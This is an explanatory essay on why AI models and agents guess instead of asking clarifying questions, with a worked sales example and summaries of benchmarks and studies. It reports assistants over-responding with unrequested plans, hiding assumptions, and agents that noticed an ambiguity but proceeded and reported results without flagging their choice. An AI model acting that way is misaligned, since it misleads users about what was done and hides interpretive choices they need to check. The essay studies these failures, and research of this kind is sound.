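# Why language models act rather than ask, and how this hides the user's part in interpreting the result

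## What does it mean for an assistant to act by default?

An assistant acts by default when it answers or carries out a task based on a guess about what the user meant, without first asking or pausing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. People give them requests in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal open. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that would change the right response. The assistant can then ask a clarifying question or guess. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a task, can do more with a guess than a chatbot can. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, contrasts a chatbot that answers and waits with an agent that reads files, runs commands and makes changes while the user watches or walks away.

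Suppose a manager uploads two quarters of sales figures and types, "What's going on with sales in the north?" The assistant returns a script that processes the file, a chart headed "Northern sales down 10%", and a five-step plan for recovering the lost sales. The file holds these figures:

| | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Price per unit | £10 | £12 | +20% |
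| Revenue | £10,000 | £10,800 | +8% |

Unit sales fell and revenue rose, so whether "sales" are up or down depends on which the manager meant. Further analysis of the file can't settle that. The manager could also have meant profit, which can't be calculated without a cost figure that the file lacks. At a cost of £6 a unit, gross profit would have risen 35%, from £4,000 to £5,400.

The assistant chose to measure sales in units, and its recovery plan depends on that choice. A manager responsible for revenue has no loss to recover, because revenue rose by £800 even though units fell by a tenth after the price rose by a fifth. Nobody had asked for a plan, and one sentence reporting those figures might have been enough.

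### Not asking, adding steps, hiding assumptions

The reply combines three behaviours that are easy to confuse. The assistant answered without asking which measure the manager had in mind. It added unrequested procedural output, meaning steps, plans, checklists, code or file changes, as opposed to explanation or discussion. It also assumed that "sales" meant units without saying so under the chart's heading.

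Each can occur without the others. If the assistant had written "Taking sales to mean units, they fell 10%; revenue rose 8%", it would still have acted by default, but it would have stated its assumption and added no plan. It could have asked "units or revenue?", received an answer, and added a five-step plan anyway. Asking about one choice doesn't settle the others, so it could also have asked which quarters to compare and then chosen units without saying so.

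*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes one of these distinctions in a study of deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. It sorts the agents' replies to underspecified queries into Ask (the agent asks the user a question), Assume (it states an assumption and proceeds) and Unaware (it proceeds with no sign of having noticed a gap). The agent acts without asking in both Assume and Unaware replies, but only Assume replies let the reader see the guess. Readers need to see it because the usual checks on a report will not reveal a wrong reading of the query. When Wen and colleagues removed details from queries, the reports met the original need less well, yet the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly in the two agents whose citations they could score, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A reader could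 therefore find every reference sound in a report that answered a broader or different question.

Whether a list of steps counts as unrequested depends on the request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, compares two replies to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An early model's reply is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The richer, more recent style has a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a note about seeing a clinician. Lambert presents the richer style as what people have come to expect, and "how can I" does invite steps. The manager's "What's going on" does not obviously invite them, so the recovery plan is a fair candidate for over-response, a reply that supplies more than the user reasonably asked for.

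Coding agents can also do more than they were asked to do. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns developers that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (since succeeded by newer models) tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested.

### What people leave out

Wen and colleagues also collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared each opening query with the version the researcher eventually arrived at. In 176 of the 203 pairs, the final version contained information that the opening query lacked. Of those 176 opening queries, 45% lacked scope (a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria or format; some lacked more than one. Three people is a small sample, but the categories fit the manager's question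 well. "Sales" is loose terminology, the scope is incomplete without a period for comparison, and the manager stated no preference about the kind of answer.

People can leave these gaps without being careless. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A manager whose bonus depends on revenue may never think to say "revenue". Greater skill at the task does not remove the difficulty, because an assistant that could carry out either analysis perfectly would still not know which one to run.

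### The interpretive role

Here, framing means the choices someone must make to turn a loose request into a definite task, such as which quantity to measure and what counts as success. The user's interpretive role has three parts: setting the question, setting the standard for an answer, and judging what the result means. For the manager, setting the question includes choosing between units and revenue. Setting the standard means deciding whether a description is enough or whether the answer has to explain the fall in units, and how strong the evidence for that explanation must be. Judging the result means deciding whether the fall is bad news. If the company raised the price because its factory could not keep up with orders, it may have wanted to lose a tenth of its volume.

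Long before chat assistants, data analysts knew that problems are hard to frame. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and follows one project at a firm it calls CarCorp. The firm sells car dealers the details of people who want a loan but have poor or thin credit histories, and its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The business team decided that a lead was good if a dealer could finance it. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the teams used credit scores instead. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. A good lead now meant a person with a score above 500, and the task was to sort people into two groups.

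Many leads came with only a score range, and the range from 476 to 525 straddled the cut-off. At best, the models were slightly better than a coin flip at separating the people in that range, and the company halted the project. One analyst later attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling apart different kinds of low score, and didn't mention the original difficulty of saying what makes a lead good.

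Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies, each standing in for the one before. They argue more broadly that people negotiate a problem's formulation throughout a project, constrained by the data they have, rather than simply settling it at the start. This is one case, among human colleagues, and their concern is fairness. But the case is relevant to assistants because many substantive decisions lay between the request and the computation. At CarCorp, people who knew the business argued over them for months. An assistant asked to "improve the quality of our leads" could pass through a similar chain within one reply and return only the sorting program. The CarCorp case cannot answer the empirical question of whether users still exercise their judgement when they receive work in that form.

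### How people check that they understand each other

In conversation, people resolve most such gaps without much thought. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of how. People check that they understand each other well enough to go on, a process called grounding. They try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which need not be perfect understanding. The criterion depends on what they are doing. For example, a manager idly curious about the north needs less precision than one drafting a board paper.

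On this account, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase a speaker offers some words, and in the acceptance phase the listener gives evidence of having understood them. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. They argue that although he had uttered a question, he had not succeeded in asking it until she had checked.

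Listeners give evidence of understanding by nodding or saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by producing a fitting next turn, such as an answer to a question. A reply that does not fit exposes the misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a Marx Brothers joke in which Chico, asked where a woman can get hold of him, says that he is very ticklish. But "Northern sales down 10%" fits the manager's question under either meaning of "sales", so it looks like evidence of understanding even when the assistant has chosen the wrong one. When the assistant leaves its assumption unstated, the manager gets no cue to correct it.

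The theory does not imply that an assistant should ask about everything, because Clark and Brennan hold that the parties try to minimise their combined effort, a principle they call least collaborative effort. Speakers often offer a rough utterance and rely on the listener to help repair it, because perfecting it alone would take more work overall. On this view, a loose request is normal from someone who expects a partner to query it if necessary. Asking "units?" takes half a second face to face, but changing speakers takes more effort in typed media, so people try to do more within a single turn. We should therefore expect a sensible partner at a keyboard to do some acting by default. The unrequested plan is harder to defend on these grounds, because it gives the manager five steps to read. Clark and Brennan cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to give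 as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to language models. It tests for three grounding acts: clarification, which checks something the user has already said ("do you mean revenue?"); follow-up, which seeks more on the same subject ("when did the price change?"); and acknowledgement ("I see"). It argues that building common ground is first the model's job, since the user knows things about the task that the model does not. The models tested, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, mostly wrote as though the common ground already existed, but newer models ask more.

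### Where an assistant's defaults come from

Developers build an assistant in stages, and then wrap it in instructions and software. Any of these layers can affect whether it asks.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar.

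In instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model on requests paired with good responses, formatted as a chat. The objective is still next-token prediction, but from these examples the model learns to answer a request and then stop.

Preference optimisation trains a model towards the responses that judges preferred when shown alternatives. In the classic version, the developer first fits a reward model to the judges' choices. It gives each response a score r, and the developer models the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A clarifying question, if it appears among the alternatives at all, is scored against finished answers on the same scale.

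In what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, such as mathematics or code, whose answers a program can check without a judge. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. This stage and the two before it are part of post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

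A system prompt is text that a product's developer puts before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can supply the date, set a persona (Lambert's example is a chatbot that talks like a pirate) or set a policy on when to act. Developers can use one of Anthropic's sample prompts to have Claude infer the most likely useful action and proceed, or another to have it change nothing without a clear instruction. The same model can therefore behave in opposite ways in different products.

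The harness is the software around an agent that gives it tools, instructions and, sometimes, a way to ask the user questions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a Claude agent asks clarifying questions by calling a dedicated tool, which pauses the work and shows the user one to four multiple-choice questions. If a developer restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits this one, the agent cannot ask these questions. Subagents, which a main agent starts to do parts of a job, do not have the tool at all. When an agent never asks questions in a test, the cause may therefore be the harness as much as the model.

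### Asking permission and asking what the user means

The same documentation distinguishes two reasons for an agent to pause. It may need permission to use a tool, for instance to delete a file, or it may need to know what the user wants. When an agent asks for permission, it takes its interpretation of the task as given and checks one action. In the sales example, the assistant might have asked, "May I run this script on your file?" If the manager clicked yes, the script would count units, but the manager would have approved only running the code, not the assistant's interpretation of "sales". Conversely, even when an agent fully understands an instruction to delete a folder, it may still need to ask for confirmation.

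Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns from late 2025 and early 2026, as classified by Claude. Claude Code stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to seek approval before an action in 11%. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches, which can partly serve as a clarifying question if the approaches reflect different readings of the request.

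Safeguards against risky actions do not ensure that an agent checks its interpretation of a request. Anthropic's sample prompt for cautious agents tells the model to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, and encourages it to carry on with local, reversible work. Drawing a chart of the wrong quantity is local and reversible, so the agent would do it without asking.

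## How often do chat assistants answer instead of asking?

Most studies, whether they use logs of real conversations or test models on questions known to be unclear, find that assistants usually answer rather than ask. How often they answer depends on the model, its instructions and what the researchers counted as asking. Logs show what assistants do in ordinary use, but researchers can't be sure what each user meant. Tests avoid that problem but reveal little about how often people ask unclear questions.

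### What assistants did in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared three collections of English conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat record people talking to products built on OpenAI's models. WildChat's users shared their chats in return for free access, and Bing Chat was Microsoft's assistant at the time. In the third collection, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant, which gives a human baseline.

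GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the grounding acts in each turn. Besides clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements, the labels covered over-responses and two ways in which users deal with a failure. In a repair, the user corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"). In a reformulation, the user puts the same request in other words. Three of the researchers labelled ten dialogues from each collection by hand, and the model's labels scored 0.75 against theirs on a measure (F1) where 1 is perfect. These are the shares of turns that contained each act:

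| | People talking to a model | People talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User repairs | 18% | 3% |
| User reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant over-responds | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues stress that users clarified three times as often as models did. But people playing the assistant clarified no more often than the models, so a rate of 2% doesn't by itself indicate poor conversation. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in how often they asked follow-ups. Users of the two chat products asked 15.6 times more follow-ups than the assistants, compared with only 1.7 times more in MultiWOZ, where people played the assistant. The human assistants kept seeking information as the conversation developed, while the models left nearly all of that to the user.

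The figures for over-response are the main evidence on unrequested output. Turns often received this label because they answered questions the user might ask next. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a story and receives advice on how to plan one, followed by a sample story. The label also covers replies that are merely too long, so only an unknown part of the 45% contains unrequested steps, plans or code.

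GPT-4o-mini also had to judge how much a user had reasonably asked for. The comparison with people is rough because the tasks in MultiWOZ differ from those in the chat logs, as the researchers warn, and a person who has to type every word has a reason to be brief. Only a very large error could close the gap between 45% and 5%, but the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

Users often had to correct or reword a request after the assistant answered. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous half hour. In WildChat, 12% of opening turns signalled a failure of understanding, but the figure rose to 30% for turns that came right after such a failure. An early misunderstanding might cause later ones, or some requests might be hard for these models, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

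The same researchers built a test, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, whether the user would go on to ask for more, correct the assistant, clarify something or do none of these. They kept only requests where the prediction was confident and correct. To pass, an assistant had to ask a follow-up or clarifying question if the user had later done any of these things, and ask nothing otherwise. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models they tried averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from picking at random. The models passed on 96% of requests that needed no question and about 2% of those that needed one.

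The scoring rule partly explains that result. If a user receives a story and then types "make it longer", that counts as a follow-up. The exchange is then scored as a case where the assistant should have asked a question before writing, though many users would rather have had the story first.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

An assistant might fail to ask because it doesn't notice that a question has several readings, or it might notice and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tried to tell these cases apart using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions with their possible readings. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

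Su and Cardie put the questions to ten models in two ways. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60–80% of the time. When they asked the models to answer, the rate of direct answers was typically above 95%, for ambiguous and clear questions alike. The models that asked most, from Anthropic's Claude family, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. (A reply could contain both an answer and a question.)

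The title's claim that models know when a question is ambiguous is weaker than it looks, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that said "ambiguous" at random seven times in ten would identify 70% of the ambiguous questions without recognising ambiguity. GPT-4 leaned towards calling questions clear and identified only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. In the answering task, Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly, so a model that answered without asking was following instructions. The models were also old by the time the study appeared in May 2026. The newest, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, were released in April 2025, and the rest included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small Qwen2.5 models.

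The effect of retrieved text is harder to attribute to the instructions, which were the same with and without it. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages along with the question, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often and were more inclined to judge a question clear. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, the sales file in the manager's request could discourage a question in the same way, because it contains an answer under either meaning of "sales".

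### Newer models ask more, but not everywhere

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of change across model generations. It tested 25 models on six behaviours that the researchers believe support a user's control over their own decisions, including asking clarifying questions. For this behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information, and the researchers filtered these down to 500 varied ones. OpenAI's o3 then scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults. For instance, a reply lost four points if it asked questions but none about the most important missing information.

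The mean score was 24.2%. This is an average mark, so it does not mean that models asked in 24.2% of replies. The average also hides a wide spread:

| Models | Score on asking |
|---|---|
| 12 of the older models | under 10% each |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 (Thinking), Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.2% to 81.4% |

According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the twelve lowest-scoring models almost never asked. By the second half of 2025, the leading models from three developers were asking useful questions on a test where most of their predecessors had asked none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so a year earlier, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. It is not yet clear whether the newer models share this weakness, which matters because most products add their own instructions.

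A medical study from May 2026 found much less encouraging results, even for two models that are newer still. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested models for premature closure, the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. They tested the two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and three older ones, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the experiments between November 2025 and April 2026, using 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health queries with marking criteria written by physicians. Physicians had tagged 181 of these conversations as lacking necessary context but carrying no obvious sign of danger.

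The models answered between 73.2% (GPT-5.4) and 96.1% (DeepSeek R1) of those 181 queries without asking for clarification. In one case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice before recommending follow-up care.

Failure rates were far lower, between 5% and 36%, on underspecified queries that might be urgent than on low-risk ones. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing context. The comparison doesn't quite support that, because they scored the two kinds of query differently. A model failed a low-risk query if it didn't ask a question, but failed an urgent one if it didn't direct the patient to appropriate care, which it could do without asking anything.

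Handler and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test in which they removed the correct option from half the questions and let the models abstain. The models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. The questions were clear, so the test measures failure to abstain more than failure to ask, but the two are plausibly related.

GPT-5 scored above 60% on Sturgeon and colleagues' test, yet GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, answered nearly three-quarters of the low-risk health queries outright. The instructions could explain part of the difference. Handler and colleagues' standard prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", and a model may reasonably take "direct" as a reason not to ask. The requests also differ. GPT-4.1 wrote Sturgeon and colleagues' requests so that each had an obvious gap, whereas a patient's account of hand tremors seems complete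 to a reader who doesn't know what a doctor would ask. A model could therefore have learned to spot obvious gaps but still miss those that take expertise to notice.

In programming, too, nearly all the models tested in *ClarifyCodeBench* (July 2026) asked fewer clarifying questions before writing code than annotators judged necessary. Letting a model reason at length before replying improved the code but did not produce more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than others, but many of its questions missed the ambiguities that mattered, so the count alone overstates how well it clarified requests. Agents also sometimes ask unnecessary questions. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks, an automated judge flagged such questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

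### People guess too, and then check

These tests treat asking as the right response to an ambiguous request, but people often do something else. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found this in 100 dialogues from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure and describes it to the other, the builder, who places the blocks. Annotators had already marked where a word such as "that" could refer to more than one thing and where players asked questions.

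Builders almost never asked about an ambiguous reference. Most of these ambiguities were harmless, since nobody needs to know exactly what "that" covers when an architect says "that's perfect". Occasionally a wrong guess caused a mistake. In one dialogue, the builder misunderstood "the previous one" and placed blocks incorrectly. After the architect corrected the work, the builder fixed it and asked, "like that?"

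The builders usually checked by asking that short question. They acted on a guess, showed the result and invited correction. When they asked before building, they mostly wanted to learn a missing property such as colour or orientation ("what color blocks?"), or to confirm a pattern they thought they had spotted ("both sides or just this one?").

Madge and colleagues then gave several open models the same dialogues up to the same points. The models asked more than people had about ambiguous references, and less about uncertainty in the task. None adopted the habit of acting and then asking "like that?" The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, asked five relevant questions about ambiguous references to objects in the scene, where the human builders had asked none. However, the corpus contains only 16 such references, and the prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction might be unclear.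 The study therefore shows that these models could ask sensible questions when told to, but not how often they would have asked unprompted.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to lead reliably to asking. Madge and colleagues also found that models asked more when they reasoned first. Llama 2 13B, for instance, asked 276 questions without a reasoning prompt and 327 with an example of step-by-step reasoning, but the example ended in a clarifying question that the model could have copied. *ClarifyCodeBench* found no such increase, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did no better than the others on Rifts.

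The builders' behaviour suggests that a low rate of clarification is less worrying when mistakes are easy to see and fix. Both players could see the blocks, and removing a wrong one took seconds. But a manager who reads "Northern sales down 10%" can't see that the assistant chose to measure sales in units, and the assistant hasn't asked whether that is what the manager wanted.

### Advice for people who wanted to be heard

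Unrequested help is easiest to recognise when a person shares a feeling and receives a plan. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as therapists, and compared their replies with transcripts of motivational interviewing. This style of therapy draws out a client's own reasons for change. In the human sessions, problem-solving was more common where raters had judged the therapy to be poor. All four models did more of it than the average human therapist, by 8.5 percentage points for the smaller Llama model and 31.9 for GPT-4, and more even than the therapists in the poor sessions. The software that classified the replies was far from perfect, but a separate count of the words the models used supported the same finding.

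*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern without telling the chatbots to be therapists. Seven chatbots, as of 1 May 2024, and 17 licensed therapists replied to the same two scripted accounts, one of a relationship problem and one of depression and social anxiety. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 for the therapists, and asked for more detail 3.4 times, compared with 6.6. The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words. The script didn't change in response to the replies, so asking questions couldn't lead to a better answer, but this was equally true for the therapists and the chatbots.

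By 2026 the pattern had partly reversed. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra write the therapist's next turn in transcripts of real sessions, mostly of cognitive behavioural therapy. All three models asked questions more often than the clinicians had. In many places the model kept probing where the patient had already said enough and the clinician had moved on.

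The study does not show that assistants now ask too much in general. Its prompt cast the models as clinicians, and cognitive behavioural therapists, who teach and set exercises, are more directive than the interviewers in Chiu and colleagues' comparison. The models' behaviour also changed with the context. When GPT 5.6 Terra ran whole sessions with a simulated patient, it asked far fewer questions and tended strongly to plan actions.

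*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models in conditions closer to ordinary chat, with no assigned role or system prompt. In 35 of the benchmark's scenarios, a distressed person wants only to be heard. Ariel and Laban scored the replies without knowing which model had written them, and counted a reply as a failure if it offered problem-solving in place of support. GPT-4o failed on 5 of the 33 replies they could score (15.2%), and GPT-5.4 on 2 of 35 (5.7%). Mistral 7B, a small open model, failed 41.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed 22.9% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, never failed.

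With so few scenarios, all written by the authors, the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. The scoring may also miss some over-response, since a reply that comforts the person properly and then adds a few tips could pass.

The same benchmark also tests the reverse failure, offering comfort when the person needs practical help. In one example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. GPT-4o offered reassurance instead of substance, or encouraged a plan that couldn't work, in 17% of the 130 scenarios designed to invite this, and GPT-5.4 did so in none. Simply training a model to give less advice would make these failures more likely.

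Chat assistants can also give the answer to people who have said they don't want it. In another part of their benchmark, Sturgeon and colleagues simulated students who asked for help working something out without being told the solution. The typical reply gave a detailed explanation or a step-by-step procedure and then stated the answer at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. The students had specified what kind of help they wanted, so the models weren't filling a gap in the request.

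### From a test score to ordinary use

None of these figures is the rate at which assistants do harm by guessing. For a guess to do harm, several things have to happen in turn, and the overall rate is the product of four shares:

harmful guesses = U × G × W × M

Here U is the share of requests that are underspecified, G is the share of underspecified requests that the assistant answers without asking, W is the share of these guesses that are wrong, and M is the share of wrong guesses that the user doesn't notice until they have caused a problem. Tests built from ambiguous questions measure G but set U in advance.

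Suppose G is 95%, close to what Su and Cardie found. If a fifth of requests are underspecified (U), a tenth of guesses are wrong (W) and users miss half of the wrong ones (M), then about 1% of requests end in harm. If instead half of requests are underspecified and 40% of guesses are wrong, the figure is 9.5%. The values of U, W and M are invented, but they show that harm can differ tenfold at the same test score.

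Most of the tests also don't distinguish silent guesses from stated ones. Su and Cardie sorted replies into answering, refusing and asking, so a reply that began "Taking this to mean the 1982 film" would have counted as a direct answer. Handler and colleagues marked a low-risk reply as premature if it answered without seeking clarification. Wen and colleagues' scheme for research agents has a separate category for stated assumptions, so it is better suited to measuring whether users can see what the model chose for them.

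Conversation logs are closer to ordinary use, and the repairs in 18% of user turns show that many replies weren't what people wanted. But users can only repair misunderstandings they notice. If the manager reads "Northern sales down 10%", thanks the assistant and starts on the recovery plan, the conversation looks successful in the log.

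## What happens when an agent builds on an unstated guess?

A chat assistant that guesses wrong gives one wrong reply, but an agent carries its guess into every later step. The user may then receive a working program, clean test results and a report that all depend on that guess. The agent's own checks are unlikely to expose the mistake because they compare the work with the agent's reading of the request, not with what the user wanted.

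### One question, two opposite findings

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (March 2026), Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao had 150 AI agents analyse the same financial data and report whether trading volume had changed. According to Kowal's *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, 90 agents reported that it had grown by about 6% a year and 60 that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Some agents had measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Estimates within each group were almost identical, and when a question could be read only one way, all the agents converged.

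Both findings can be true. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their average price. If the number of shares falls by 5% a year while the average price rises by 11.6%, dollar volume grows by about 6% a year, because 0.95 × 1.116 ≈ 1.06. In the manager's sales figures for the north, units likewise fell while revenue rose.

When several runs of an analysis agree, this shows that the agents calculated consistently, but it is weak evidence that they measured the quantity the user had in mind. Kowal notes that different models had different default readings, so repeated runs of one model may repeat one choice. Suppose a model reads "volume" as dollars 95% of the time. Five independent runs would then all choose dollars 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a careful user who trusted the result because the runs agreed would probably never learn that there was a choice.

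### A valid prediction of the wrong thing

The same problem can affect much longer tasks. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested agents that build predictive models from data. Someone has to decide which quantity to predict (the target) and how to score the predictions (the metric). The researchers took tasks from two existing collections and made a second version of each with one of those decisions left open. In 51 tasks the data contained two plausible targets, and in 61 the instructions no longer named the metric. They scored both versions by the original rules, so they could attribute a lower score on the second version to the missing detail.

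They made a rival target by reassigning the true column's values to different rows, in an order based on features that had little to do with the true target. Both columns therefore contained the same values, and in most tasks a standard model could predict either about equally well. Neither statistical methods nor other language models could identify the true column reliably better than chance.

One of these tasks uses records from a bike-sharing scheme. In the original, the agent has to forecast the number of bikes rented each hour, stored in a column called "count". In the altered version, that column is called val_1, the rival column is val_2, the other columns have uninformative names, and the agent is told only to predict the "value".

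The val_1 column already held total rentals, and val_2 was the rival column the researchers had invented. Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as rentals by casual and registered riders and added them to get a total. This was a sensible inference, since the original data records those two groups separately. The agent trained a model on the meaningless sum and saved its predictions in the required format. It scored 0.692, down from 0.937 on the original task. When the researchers let it ask a question first, it found out which column to predict and scored 0.937 again.

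No step would have produced an error message. The sum was a column of ordinary numbers, the model could learn to predict it, and the scoring program accepted the file. The agent could have held back some rows to test its model, as analysts normally do, but it would have been comparing the predictions with its own invented total.

The other agents made similar mistakes. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the 51 tasks with two possible targets:

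| | Chose a wrong target | Score, clear task | Score, ambiguous task | Score after one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The error rates of 39–63% partly reflect the test's design. With two equally plausible columns, an agent that guesses should be wrong about half the time. An agent that always chose val_1 would have been wrong in 20 of the 51 tasks, or 39%, which matches the best model's error rate. The more important finding is that the agents went ahead even though they could have stopped or told the user that the choice was still open. They had nobody to ask in this condition.

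Stoisser and colleagues write in their introduction that the agents flagged the ambiguity in none of these tasks, but in their audit of the final answers, GPT-5.4 invited the user to correct its choice 4% of the time. The other four models never did. The share of answers that named the chosen target without inviting correction ranged from 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash. A user who knew the data well could have caught the mistake from such an answer, but other users would have had no reason to think that another column was possible.

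Some of the agents had noticed that the target was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned this in its working notes or code in 64% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%. This is better evidence than Su and Cardie's chat experiment that models recognise ambiguity and answer anyway, because nobody had prompted these agents to look for it. The two smallest models almost never mentioned the ambiguity, so they may have missed it.

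### When the missing detail doesn't stop the work

A missing metric is harder to notice because the agent still knows what to predict. In one task, the agent predicts which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. The original instructions specify the score as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen successful request above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half.

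An agent that knows it is scored on ranking should submit probabilities. Suppose it gives one request a 45% chance of success and another a 10% chance, and only the first succeeds. The agent ranked them correctly, so it earns full credit. If it had rounded both predictions to "no", the two requests would have tied and it would have earned half credit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't told the metric, it submitted only yes-or-no predictions, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. After learning the metric, it scored 0.609.

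Across the 61 tasks, the agents optimised for a different metric in 5–18% of runs. They mentioned the gap in their working notes in at most 9% of runs, far less often than with the two-target tasks. Stoisser and colleagues report a higher overall rate of silent failure, 16–62%, because they also count runs in which the agent made no real attempt and, for example, submitted a constant. The missing metric probably didn't cause most of those, because for four of the five models such submissions were about as common when the agent had been able to ask about the metric.

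In a third version of the test, the agent could look at the data and then ask one question of up to 50 words before building anything. Claude Haiku 4.6 played the expert and answered truthfully, but only on the point the agent raised. Asking recovered roughly 60–90% of the score lost to an unclear target, and nearly all of the smaller loss from a missing metric. Real colleagues can be slow, unavailable or unsure, so asking will often recover less in practice.

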